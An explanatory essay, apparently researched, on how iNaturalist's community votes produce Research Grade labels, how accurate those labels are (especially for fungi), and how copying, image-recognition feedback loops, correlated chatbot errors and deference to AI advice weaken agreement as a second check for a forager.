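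An observation can also reach Research Grade with a less specific label. If the community agrees on *Amanita* and votes that the evidence can't support anything more specific, the observation becomes Research Grade as *Amanita*. This vote is a good way to record uncertainty, but members often misuse it. In December 2025 iNaturalist counted about 20,000 observations that had become Casual as a result, for example because people voted before the Community Taxon had changed to the name they had in mind. The site now resets the votes whenever the Community Taxon changes. It also disables the vote while the two labels differ, unless the observer has opted out of the Community Taxon.

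Observers may reject the community's label, either on one observation or on all of their own. The Observation Taxon then stays at whatever the observer chose. This option is a remnant of an older system. Ken-ichi (2011) explained in *data quality assessment* that Research Grade, when it began, required most identifications to match or refine the observer's own. This left observers in control even after they lost interest. Ken-ichi (2014) described in *community identifications* how newcomers added a few records and left, so other people's corrections never took effect. iNaturalist introduced the Community Taxon to fix this, with an opt-out for people who, like Ken-ichi, preferred to keep control.

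An observer who opts out still needs the community's agreement for an observation to reach Research Grade. If the community settles on a conflicting name, the observation becomes Casual, but the name the observer chose stays at the top of the page. A walker who insisted on "termite mushroom" could keep that heading no matter how many people identified the mushroom as a death cap.

Since 2 October 2025, the Observation Taxon and the Community Taxon must match before an observation can become Research Grade. Previously, if one person identified a subspecies and another identified only the species, the site could show the subspecies as Research Grade even though only one person had identified it. According to a staff statement quoted in *Needs ID at subspecies*, older observations keep their status until somebody adds or changes something on them, which includes marking them as a favourite.

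The new rule has a drawback, which a woodpecker enthusiast describes in *Observation left at needs ID even with 2/3rds agreement on species level*. If the first identification names a subspecies, the observation can stay at Needs ID even when two or more people agree on the species. One such record also disappeared from GBIF, an international database of species records. The complaint is fair, since nobody doubted the species. But the subspecies proposed in that case lived well outside the area and nobody could have recognized it reliably by sight, so the old rule would have passed along a bad name. The observer eventually withdrew the name. In January 2026 iNaturalist demonstrated a further change to subspecies labels and asked its members to vote on it.

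### Why every vote counts equally

A specialist's identification has the same weight as a new user's, and so does a computer vision suggestion that a user has accepted. In *taxonomy strike*, an expert identifier calls giving accepted suggestions equal weight "a profoundly bad policy", because many of the people who accept suggestions soon leave and never correct them.

Members proposed giving experts more weight as soon as they heard about the Community Taxon. In the 2014 discussion, one suggested certifying people for a particular group of organisms in a particular area. Another answered that experts also make mistakes when identifying organisms from photographs, especially invertebrates. Ken-ichi left reputation out of the new system and said that if it were ever added, it would be "earned, not bestowed from on high".

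Three years later iNaturalist tested whether earned reputation would be useful. iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) compared about 3,000 observations with experts' opinions. For each observation, staff added up its identifiers' past "wins" and "fails" with the same taxon. A win meant being first to propose a name that the community later adopted, and a fail meant proposing one that the community rejected. The resulting model gave these chances that the name was right:

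| Identifiers' combined record with the taxon | Modelled chance that the name is right |
|---|---|
| No wins, no fails | 96% |
| 200 wins, no fails | 99% |
| 10 wins, 10 fails | 62% |

A long record of success usefully cuts the modelled error rate from 4% to 1%, but a record of fails makes a larger difference. A weighting system might therefore do more good by discounting people who often disagree with the consensus than by giving experts more weight. The model's weaknesses, as noted in the post, are that it assumes experts are always right and identifiers are independent of one another. Its definition of a fail is also awkward, because a specialist who correctly contradicts a popular mistake gets a fail unless enough others come to agree.

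The post calls the existing Research Grade threshold "pretty naive", but it also warns that scores might turn identification into a game, and that people might not be able to tell why one observation passed and another didn't.

Members have debated whether to weight identifications by reputation. In *Implement an iSpot style reputation system*, a professional entomologist complained that correcting a misidentified fly often only moves the label up to its family or order, and that several more people must then be found to complete the correction. The entomologist wanted weight to depend on both credentials and a person's record with each group of organisms. An opponent thought that reputation systems encourage cliques and elitism. A self-described novice, who welcomed newcomers and handled easy identifications so that experts didn't have to, said that a low score would be a reason to stop.

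Members also raised practical objections. One asked how a small number of approved experts would keep up with more than 20,000 observations a day, and another pointed out that many taxa have only one expert on the site. Somebody suggested a milder version, in which a person's votes would count in full only after they had made 25 correct identifications in a group and region. A moderator closed the thread once it became heated and said that any future system would depend on what people had done on iNaturalist, not on outside qualifications.

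The case for weighting votes is stronger for mushrooms than for giraffes. Where one specialist knows a group, as in the map of the Canadian Rockies, two beginners who agree on the wrong name can keep the specialist's answer off the label. But if the specialist's vote were enough to decide the label, it would rest on one person's word, which foragers try to avoid. Weighting votes and requiring at least two qualified people would deal with both problems, but would leave many more observations without a species name.

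### How other sites decide

iRecord, a British recording site, gives the decision to expert verifiers. They accept a record, change its name or reject it, as Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, explain. Automatic checks warn the verifier if a species is out of its range, hard to identify or outside its usual flight period. Verifiers can also accept a record as merely "plausible", according to a member in *Rampant guessing of IDs*, which is a useful grade that iNaturalist lacks. iRecord's app suggests names from photographs, and the site plans to show those suggestions to verifiers, but it doesn't use the software to verify anything. On iNaturalist, by contrast, an accepted suggestion is a vote.

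The weakness of relying on verifiers is that their mistakes may last. A writer in *about expert verification* argues that iNaturalist keeps every observation open to review, while other databases often offer no way even to contact someone about an error. This is an advantage, but the writer goes too far in adding that a mistake needs only one person to see it. On iNaturalist, one person can usually start a correction but not finish it.

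iSpot, another British site, weights opinions by reputation. People earn reputation separately for each broad group of organisms, largely through the agreement of others who already have it, so a respected botanist may count for little on fungi. Members in *Implement an iSpot style reputation system* describe a scale from 1 to 1,000. On that scale, a known expert can outweigh a whole class of students agreeing with one another.

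eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's site for bird sightings, starts from the report and not from a vote. Automatic filters hold the species and numbers that are normal for each region and time of year. If a report falls outside them, the site asks the observer for details and a volunteer reviewer for that region examines it. This suits birds, since most sightings come without a photograph, and place, date and number say a good deal about whether a report is likely. It would do less for the walker. A filter would let through the name of a common edible mushroom even if the specimen was a death cap, and it would have stopped Virginia's first record of the poisonous webcap, although that identification was correct.

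## How often is the agreed label right?

In most of iNaturalist's own tests, about 95% of Research Grade labels were correct. The figure is probably lower for fungi, and the tests have weaknesses that matter more for pale mushrooms than for mallards.

### How iNaturalist tests its labels

iNaturalist began its Observation Accuracy Experiments in January 2024. Staff draw a random sample from the whole database and send parts of it to "validators", members with a record of identifying the organisms concerned. The validators add the most specific identification they can. As iNaturalist's *Journal archives for January 2024* (2024) explains, staff then assume that the validators are right and compare their identifications with the label each observation already had.

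To qualify for a taxon in the first round, a member needed at least three "improving identifications" of it. iNaturalist uses this term for the first suggestion of a taxon that the community later agrees with. Suppose one person identifies a mushroom as *Amanita*, a second says death cap, and a third agrees with the second. The second person gets credit for death cap, the first and second both get credit for *Amanita*, and the third gets none. Requiring these identifications is a sensible way to look for knowledge, since anyone can click "agree".

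Staff score the observations as follows:

- Correct: the validators gave the same taxon as the label, or a more specific one within it.
- Incorrect: they named something on a different branch of the tree of life, or went back to a broader group and rejected the more specific name.
- Uncertain: they gave a broader group without rejecting the label, they disagreed with one another, or no qualified person responded.

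The published accuracy is the percentage of observations labelled correctly, so a result of 95% means that the labels on the other 5% were either wrong or uncertain.

### The results so far

For the first round, staff sampled 1,000 observations and invited 1,232 members, of whom 887 took part. On average, four participants looked at each observation. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 95% of the sample's 534 Research Grade observations were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect.

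Only 13 Research Grade labels were incorrect. For eight of them, the validators chose a taxon on a different branch of the taxonomic tree. For three, they thought the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. The other two observations combined photographs of different organisms. iNaturalist estimated that the site had about 350,000 such observations and therefore added the Research Grade condition that excludes them.

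Many validators complained about receiving species from parts of the world they didn't know, so for the second round iNaturalist required three improving identifications from the same continent, and later from the same country. The third round was ten times as large as the first two, and over 2,750 validators took part.

| Round | Observations sampled | Where validators needed experience | Research Grade labels correct |
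|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| March–April 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country, where possible | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

Labels that haven't reached Research Grade are less reliable. In the February 2024 round, 79% of labels on Needs ID observations were correct. In the next round, a validator received an observation of a bracket fungus. An inexperienced user had accepted its species name from the image-recognition software, and nobody else had identified it. The validator thought the evidence couldn't support anything more specific than an order.

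The drop to 91% in December 2025 doesn't mean that more labels were wrong. iNaturalist counted about 5,000 correct Research Grade labels, 76 incorrect ones and roughly 450 uncertain ones. The error rate would be 1.4% if all the uncertain labels were right and 9.5% if they were all wrong. The true rate is probably nearer the low end, because staff had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before, so more observations went unreviewed.

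iNaturalist goes too far in attributing "uncertain" results to a lack of qualified reviewers rather than doubt about the name. In the first round, only three of the 14 uncertain Research Grade observations had no response. Validators reviewed another seven but would not give a name as specific as the label, and they disagreed with one another about the other four. An experienced person's refusal to confirm the species is a warning to a forager, but the headline figures combine such refusals with observations that nobody reviewed.

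### Fungi and rarely recorded species

Average accuracy depends heavily on what people like to photograph. iNaturalist attributes its high accuracy largely to a small number of common, easily identified species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies. After the first round, a member pointed out that nine of the 12 animal species in the African Research Grade sample were unmistakable. The same member, who mostly identifies insects, finds wrong labels "pretty much every day".

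Fungi are a small part of the database, so the early rounds included too few to estimate their accuracy precisely. The first round had six Research Grade fungi, five of them correctly labeled. The second brought the total to 19, with an estimated accuracy of 95% and a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 100%. That range is compatible with almost no labels being wrong or with about one in four being wrong.

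The first useful figure came from the third round, in which iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 81% of Research Grade labels on common European fungi were correct, with an interval from 68% to 91%. It counted a taxon as common if it had at least 100 observations, so rarely seen species don't explain the low figure. iNaturalist was "nearly certain" that the true figure was below 90%.

The width of this estimate's interval suggests a sample of only about 50 observations. Some of the remaining 19% will have been uncertain rather than wrong. The fungi in these experiments also include rusts and mildews, which nobody would mistake for food. Staff calculated accuracy for many combinations of continent, group and rarity, so the lowest results are likely to be partly due to chance.

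Still, later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, members studied charts from a sixth round, held in early 2026 with another 10,000 observations. One noted that fungi were less likely to be identified correctly, as were taxa with 100 or fewer observations. Taxa with more than 100,000 did best. Applying the 95% average to the walker's mushroom would therefore be a mistake.

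Fungi are also difficult because biologists haven't finished working out which species exist. iNaturalist says that many widely observed mushrooms are undescribed species. In December 2025 it began testing provisional names for fungi that people have distinguished by DNA, starting with the family that contains the webcaps. If one familiar name covers several species, validators who work from photographs can all agree on the name and still fail to tell the species apart.

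Random samples are an inefficient way to test labels on rare species. After iNaturalist had assessed 12,464 Research Grade observations over four rounds, its *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reported that there were still too few observations of rare species for a confident estimate in any group. By December 2025 the total had passed 18,600, which was enough to estimate that 76% of labels on rare North American insects were correct, with an interval from 64% to 85%, based on 74 observations. Staff have suggested a separate experiment that deliberately selects rare taxa.

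Average accuracy can also be high even when identifiers often mislabel the species that matters. A member argues in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that where field guides cover only the more common species, people will give rare ones the name of the closest match in the book. Suppose a region has 1,000 observations of a common edible mushroom and 20 of a rare poisonous lookalike, and identifiers give 15 of those 20 the edible name. The edible label is right 98.5% of the time, but identifiers have missed three-quarters of the poisonous mushrooms.

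So an accuracy of 95% can't stand in for the miss rate in the earlier calculation of how many opinions a forager needs.

### How reliable are the validators?

The experiments are reliable only if the validators are right. Members qualify as validators through identifications that other members later agreed with. If a community regularly mistakes one species for another, the people who make the mistake first will collect improving identifications, and iNaturalist may then ask them to check the label. One member also noticed that if some identifiers are too confident about naming the species in a difficult genus, they may be the only people who qualify to check those names, because more cautious specialists stop at the genus.

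Three improving identifications is also a low bar, because identifications of a member's own finds count, as do accepted computer vision suggestions. One validator in the third round received a plant of the genus *Diplotaxis* because of three observations of their own. They had accepted the software's suggestion each time and couldn't really verify any of them.

Someone who can identify a taxon's species in one region may also be unable to do so in another. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a member from Tasmania explains that they must look like an expert on several genera because the island has only a few species of each. On the Australian mainland, which has more species, they can identify only the genus. A validator who doesn't know about the extra species may confirm a wrong name. Validators who recognize this limit can avoid the error by entering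 only the genus, although this makes the result less certain.

The more serious weakness is that validators could see earlier identifications, including one another's. Several members asked for a blind test. Staff replied that they wanted to measure the accuracy of observations, not the skill of validators, and that seeing earlier names wouldn't affect the result if the validators were good enough. But staff were assuming the point in dispute. A validator who is unsure between two species and sees that four people have chosen one of them has a reason to agree that doesn't come from the photograph.

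One member defended the method by comparing it to museum work, where nobody expects an expert to cover the old labels before examining a specimen. That fairly describes how taxonomists work, but a museum expert can turn the specimen over and look at it under a microscope, while validators usually have only the photographs that the earlier identifiers saw.

iNaturalist regards the error from validators as close to zero, partly because they conflicted on only 1.6% of observations in the first round and 1.2% in the second. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Validators who copy one another also produce few conflicts. During the second round, one of them told another participant that the name they had agreed with was out of date, and then remarked that the identifications were no longer independent.

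The 2017 trial behind iNaturalist's reputation model gives some idea of what blind checking might find, because its experts didn't see the existing names. In the first 1,156 comparisons, the expert's name matched or refined the label 88% of the time. The expert chose a different branch of the taxonomic tree in 8% of cases and considered the label too specific in 4%. With more than 3,000 comparisons, the share of correct labels rose to 92%. The trial seems to have included observations that hadn't reached Research Grade, so the gap between these figures and 95% doesn't measure the effect of seeing earlier names. Repeating the current experiment with half the validators blind would measure that effect.

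Staff score each label in the experiments as it stood when they drew the sample, so corrections made during an experiment count as errors found. One member was therefore mistaken to argue that the results must be too high because the sampled observations receive several extra identifications.

Some of the weaknesses lower the result instead of raising it. Validators who don't know a region's species tend to enter a genus or family, which reduces the percentage correct even when the agreed label is right. The standard of certainty also varies. The original instructions asked for the most specific identification that a validator thought was 99.99% likely to be correct. After the results came in, staff described a rule of thumb of about 99%, which allows a hundred times the risk that the organism is a lookalike.

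### Tests by outside experts

A test of plant labels in Western Australia avoids some of these problems because it relied on experts rather than people who qualified through three agreed identifications. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes an "identification blitz" in which 50 experts found that 97% of Research Grade labels were correct, as were 88% of labels on observations that still needed confirmation. Most errors were between species in the same genus.

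This is encouraging, since the state has about 11,000 described native plant species and no complete guide to them. It suggests that high accuracy isn't limited to easily recognized species such as mallards. The experts also brought more than 5,000 observations to Research Grade and refined over 2,400 broad identifications to species. But photographs often show the distinguishing features of plants more clearly than those of mushrooms, so we can't assume the same accuracy for mushrooms.

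Botanists in Florida compared iNaturalist's Research Grade observations with herbarium specimens, the dried plants that museums and universities keep for reference, for several families of flowering plants in the southeastern United States. They found low and broadly similar rates of misidentification in both. This is a strong argument that iNaturalist is good enough for a scientist choosing between the two sources. It is less useful to a forager, who can throw a mushroom away instead of relying on either source.

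### Maps and meals

An error rate of 5% can be acceptable for a map of where a species lives. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 observations of a common mushroom and 50 are wrong. If most of those 50 come from places where the mushroom also grows, the outline of the map hardly changes. The researcher can also examine the outlying points, discard doubtful ones or combine similar species.

Even for maps, a low average error rate isn't always enough. Fifty misidentified observations of a common species could make a rare one appear to live somewhere it doesn't. In *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues warn that Research Grade doesn't guarantee a correct identification and tell researchers to verify observations as appropriate. Two of the authors are iNaturalist staff.

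Someone about to eat a mushroom depends on the label for that one specimen, so even an average accuracy above 90% can leave a large risk of a fatal mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of labels are wrong and 1 in 100 of the wrong labels gives a deadly mushroom an edible species' name. The risk is then 1 in 2,000 per meal, about 500 times the one-in-a-million level suggested earlier. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the risk is still 1 in 10,000.

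The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. In most of the Western Australian mistakes, the experts agreed with the genus, which is nearly as useful as the species for many ecological questions. But in *Amanita*, someone can get the genus right and still call a death cap a Caesar's amanita. In the experiments, each mistake counts as one incorrect label, whether it is dangerous or harmless.

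The results measure whether names are correct, not whether advice about eating is safe. To learn how safe it is to rely on iNaturalist's names when deciding what to eat, researchers would have to select finds that the community had labelled as edible species, examine the specimens, and count how many were poisonous.

They would also have to do this while the finds were fresh. iNaturalist's experiments include observations that have been online for years, and one validator received some about ten years old. In the sixth round, newer observations were more often uncertain or wrong. Members disagreed about why, but one likely reason is that fewer people had had a chance to correct them. The walker has a few days at most before the mushroom rots, and has to decide using whatever identifications arrive in that time.

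## When does agreement stop being a second check?

A second identification is useful because the second person might have given a different name. Someone who copies the name already on the page would have copied a wrong one too. AI adds another way for people to agree without checking, since two people who never read each other's answers may both have taken them from the same software.

### The jury theorem

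The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set out the case for trusting a majority in his 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. Suppose *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and *n* is odd so that there are no ties. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right. The voters are also independent, which means that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

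P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right.

If identifiers are each right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each identifier is right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, the majority gets worse as more people join. For example, if each member of a club has a 40% chance of telling a local webcap from a blewit, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

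Online groups have more trouble with independence, because members usually see what others have answered before they answer themselves.

### Why sensible people copy

Copying can be reasonable, as the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

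Suppose the walker's pale mushroom is equally likely to be a death cap or a white termite mushroom, and anyone who studies the photographs reads them correctly 85% of the time. Ana goes first and says she thinks it is a termite mushroom. Ben thinks it is a death cap. His reading and Ana's cancel out, so he tosses a coin, and it comes up termite mushroom.

Carla also thinks it is a death cap. Her reading cancels Ana's, which leaves Ben's answer. She can't see his coin, and he is more likely to have read "termite mushroom" than to have read "death cap" and then lost the toss. The evidence she has therefore favours the termite mushroom, so she gives that answer. Dev, who comes next, knows that Carla would have said this whatever she saw, so he learns nothing from it and is in the same position she was. He and everyone after him give the same answer, although two of the first three people thought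 the mushroom was deadly.

This is an information cascade. With these numbers, the group settles on the right name about 90% of the time, whether ten people join or ten thousand. The majority of 101 independent voters would almost never be wrong. Abhijit Banerjee reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and showed that the outcome is bad for the group even though each person acts sensibly.

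Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. If somebody digs up the base of the stem and posts a picture of the cup, sensible members should abandon an answer that a dozen of them gave. On iNaturalist, the voting formula means that several of them would have to come back and withdraw that answer before the community's identification changed.

### What copying costs

Suppose two identifiers are each right 85% of the time, and there is only one wrong name that either would give. If they judge independently, both are right on 72.25% of finds and both are wrong on 2.25%. They therefore agree on 74.5% of finds, and the name they agree on is right about 97% of the time (72.25 ÷ 74.5).

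Now suppose the second identifier copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise judges independently. The chance that an agreed name is right becomes

[cp + (1 − c)p²] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(p² + (1 − p)²)].

| How often the second identifier copies | Finds on which they agree | Agreed names that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 97% |
| A quarter of the time | 81% | 93% |
| Half the time | 87% | 90% |
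| Always | 100% | 85% |

Copying half the time raises the error rate among agreed names from 3% to 10%. It also produces more agreement, so a community judged by how many finds it settles would seem to be doing better when its members copy.

The effect on a forager's safety is much larger. In the earlier calculation, four independent "edible" verdicts reduced the risk to about 1 in 1.4 million. If each of the last three identifiers copies the first identifier 50% of the time, the risk is about 1 in 1,200. If they always copy, it is 1 in 181, the same as with a single verdict.

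Assuming there is only one possible wrong name is pessimistic for an organism with many lookalikes, because two people who make independent mistakes will often choose different names. The assumption is more realistic for a mushroom with one well-known lookalike.

### Blind agreement

On iNaturalist, an observation can become Research Grade after the observer accepts a computer vision suggestion and a second user presses "Agree". If neither knows the species, the label is no more reliable than the software. Someone who often sees this with fungi started the thread *Thoughts on identifications using primarily Computer Vision Model*, where a member says that two computer vision identifications of X are "not even close to the same thing" as identifications by two people.

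Agreement also stops being a second check when the walker simply accepts the identifier's answer. The walker uploads "Fungi", an identifier names the species, and the walker presses Agree without checking the name. Identifiers call this "blind agreement". iNaturalist's *When should I agree with someone else's identification?* tells people to agree only if they can rule out the lookalikes themselves, and to say thanks in a comment. This isn't obvious from the button, and in *Agree"ing with other's suggestions on my observations*, a newcomer asks whether agreeing means "I've checked it out or just that I trust their judgment".

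Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of blind agreement, but identifiers think it is very common. One, in *Track and mark identifications made through "Agree?" buttons*, believes nearly every active new user does it, to acknowledge the help, to reach Research Grade or because the pictures look about right. Another, in *Blog Post Discussion*, complains that most Research Grade observations have only one serious opinion behind them. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes users confirming the software's mistakes, which typically put European or North American species in places such as Brazil. But these people spend their time correcting errors, so they probably see more blind agreement than they would in a random sample.

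iNaturalist marks identifications that people choose from the software's list, but the mark doesn't prove that they relied on it. Experts also pick names from the list to save typing. One fungus identifier looks for other clues, such as a person who jumps from morels to red *Russula* mushrooms to difficult insects and names every one to species. People have also labelled pine cones as morels, which would be hard to do with a field guide.

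*Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* provides indirect evidence from 105,218 observations of paintbrushes, a genus of wildflowers that is difficult to identify. When the first identification came from computer vision, observations reached Research Grade in a median of 3.5 days, compared with nearly eight days otherwise. People may agree more readily with the software, or they may use it more on easy plants. But only 53% of the software's names matched the eventual Research Grade label (compared with 49% for other first identifications), so many identifiers clearly did more than press Agree.

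iNaturalist could measure copying more directly by looking at names that later proved wrong. In the worked example, an independent second identifier agrees with a wrong name 15% of the time, while one who copies half the time agrees with 57.5% of them.

The site's overall accuracy can't show whether agreement is a second check. If a bird expert is right 98% of the time and observers always agree out of gratitude, 98% of the labels will be right, but only one person will have checked each one.

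### The Agree button and other remedies

In 2020 iNaturalist briefly removed most Agree buttons from observations that were already Research Grade, a change it announced in *Less agreeable observations more agreeable text formatting*. Staff suspected that people were adding redundant identifications to climb the site's leaderboards. Anyone who still wanted to agree could type the name.

Specialists objected strongly to the removal of the agree buttons. One had recently reviewed about 2,000 clownfish observations, agreeing with 99% of the names and correcting several wrong Research Grade labels, and would never have started if each agreement had required typing a name. Another member routinely adds a third identification because the usual two come from someone who doesn't know the organism and someone who does, which is "really just one solid ID". Staff restored the buttons within days.

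The objectors had the better argument, because the change kept the Agree button on observations one vote short of Research Grade, where blind agreement does the most harm, and removed it for people reviewing observations that had already reached that grade.

A coordinator in southern Africa also described a more deliberate kind of copying in the discussion. When experts correct a wrong name, "disciples" who trust them click Agree to help the correction through. The coordinator added, "Yes: we game the system!" Their labels may well be better as a result, but this shows that a formula that counts every vote equally gives people a reason to copy even when they care about accuracy.

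Members later asked iNaturalist to stop observers from agreeing with other people's names on their own finds. In *Remove ability for observers to agree with IDs on their own observations*, iNaturalist accepted that blind agreeing "is an issue" but refused to take so much control away from observers. Some observers have good reasons to agree, such as having learned to recognize the species since uploading the find or having received a DNA result. One identifier in the same thread supported removing only the agree button, because identifiers like them make mistakes and uncritical agreement entrenches those mistakes.

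For now, identifiers deal with the problem by hand. Some members in *Blog Post Discussion* say they delete their own identification once somebody has copied it, which leaves the copy without support. Others keep their identification but vote to send the observation back for further review. One posts doubtful names only as comments, so that nobody can add an agreement. Deleting and voting both depend on noticing the copy, and many prolific identifiers have turned off notifications of agreements because they receive too many.

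In *Agreeing vs. Withdrawing an Identification*, akil (2021) advises observers who aren't sure about a correction to withdraw their own identification instead of agreeing. The new name then has one supporter, and somebody else has to provide the second check. A participant in iNaturalist's 2017 blind experiment did much the same. The participant had contradicted a name based on a photograph, then learned that the person who gave the name had identified the actual specimen. The participant trusted that identification but couldn't confirm it from the photo, and so withdrew the objection without adding a vote.

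One member has proposed a higher grade that would normally require two identifiers besides the observer. This would keep an observer's agreement from counting as a check when it was only meant as thanks, but the two identifiers could still consult the same software.

### Labels that train the model

iNaturalist trains its image model on labels that members have agreed on, and then offers the model's suggestions to members. A mistake can go round this loop. Upupa epops (2018), in *ID Feedback Loop*, described how it starts with people who match their photographs to pictures on the web. They grow confident and begin naming other people's finds, whose observers agree. Eventually there are enough Research Grade observations for the software to suggest the species, and more people accept it.

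The hoverfly *Eupeodes americanus*, for example, had almost 100 Research Grade observations despite having two or three nearly identical relatives in North America. When a user named Upupa epops asked people how they had identified the species, they usually replied that their observation looked similar to lots of other Research Grade observations in the area. Many of the names may have been right, but people were relying on earlier identifications, which is how a cascade works, and software now passes those identifications along too.

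This loop is especially likely to affect rare species. A member points out in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that a rare species may have too few photographs for the model to learn it, while some of those photographs are labelled as a more common species, which trains the model to repeat the mistake. For the walker, the dangerous case would be a rare poisonous mushroom whose photographs were labelled as a common edible one.

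The usual accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this. Staff explain in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that they score the model against the community's own labels, not an expert standard, so a mistake shared by members and the model counts as correct. The problem is milder on iRecord, which also supplies accepted records to train its image classifier, because an expert verifier has normally looked at those records first. Skinner and Hutchinson report that the classifier's first suggestion matched the verified name for 83% of more than 6.2 million images.

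Human correction keeps the loop from amplifying its own errors. iNaturalist's *Vision suggestion updates* explains that if someone chooses a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, the observation becomes new training data. This can work well. When loarie (2024) announced the February 2024 model in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*, a member was pleased that the cluster fly *Pollenia rudis* had dropped out of it after a clean-up of misidentified flies.

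But in the same discussion, a wasp and bee identifier who had corrected thousands of names over several months saw no improvement in the suggestions. Corrections also take time to reach the model. iNaturalist trained its January 2026 model on data exported more than seven weeks earlier. WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026) lists the time needed to correct bad suggestions among the main frustrations reported in a survey of nearly 2,500 prolific identifiers.

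*Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) explores giving the AI model a vote in Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, as a way to correct non-experts without contradicting botanists. But if a user chose a name because the app suggested it, a vote from the model would count the same opinion twice.

### Asking a second chatbot

Asking a second chatbot is the easiest way for the walker to check the first, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the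 same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Two of the best chatbots may therefore give the walker less independent answers than two mediocre ones.

A later test found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

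Faulty questions can exaggerate these results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Such flaws may account for part of what Kim and colleagues found, especially among accurate models, which make few other mistakes.

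These studies used written questions, not photographs of mushrooms. Chatbots could still plausibly share mistakes about species, because the companies that train them probably lack pictures of the same ones. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 images of Colombian vertebrates and found that it did badly on species with few photographs. For species at the 10th percentile of available data, the predicted accuracy was 6–12% in most groups. The study covered only one model.

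Suppose two chatbots are each right 85% of the time but often share mistakes. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong in 60% of cases, and in 90% of those cases it gives the same wrong name. When the two agree, they are right about 91% of the time, which is close to the result for a person who copies half the time.

Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about 90% of the cases where the majority failed, some model had the correct answer. A lawyer would still have to work out which answer to believe. The walker doesn't need to, because they can throw the mushroom away if any answer mentions a possible death cap, though agreement that it is safe would still be a poor reason to eat it.

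### Asking a person who has seen the answer

A human checker may know things the chatbots don't, but can still be swayed by their answer. The best evidence comes from other tasks that involve judging images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

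Laypeople also defer to an AI when the evidence is in front of them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a task in which people classify simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with advice from a fictitious AI that is always wrong about one kind of sample. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a version of this task. People with the AI's advice misclassified about a third of the samples the AI got wrong, while people without advice misclassified 4% of them. Telling participants beforehand that the AI could make mistakes barely helped while they had its advice. Their error rate was 32%, compared with 35% without the warning. This suggests that a chatbot's disclaimer may do little to keep its users alert.

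How much a checker's agreement is worth depends on how they respond to right and wrong names:

odds that the name is right after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreeing if it is right ÷ chance of agreeing if it is wrong).

The ratio in brackets is 85 ÷ 15, or 5.7, for an independent identifier who is right 85% of the time. It falls to 1.6 for one who copies half the time, and to 1 for one who always copies, so that agreement adds nothing. If all the radiologists' wrong ratings followed the wrong suggestions, the ratio was about 1 for the inexperienced group and 1.5 for the very experienced. The true ratios may be higher, since some wrong ratings may have differed from the suggestion. Even so, an expert may be a much weaker check after seeing an AI's answer than before.

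The remedy is to ask for the person's judgement first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with people who judged the guilt of defendants, and wrong AI advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before deciding. When iRecord starts showing the classifier's suggestions to verifiers, it could reveal them only after the verifier has entered a name. It has logged those suggestions in its app since March 2025, along with the recorder's choice and the verifier's decision, so it could also check whether verifiers begin to accept more of the classifier's mistakes.

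A walker who takes a mushroom to a mycological society can get an independent opinion by handing it over before mentioning what the chatbot said. If the identifier already knows the chatbot's answer, the check is still useful if they examine something the chatbot never saw. The answer may sway someone looking only at a photograph of the cap, but a cup at the base of the stem is hard to dismiss.

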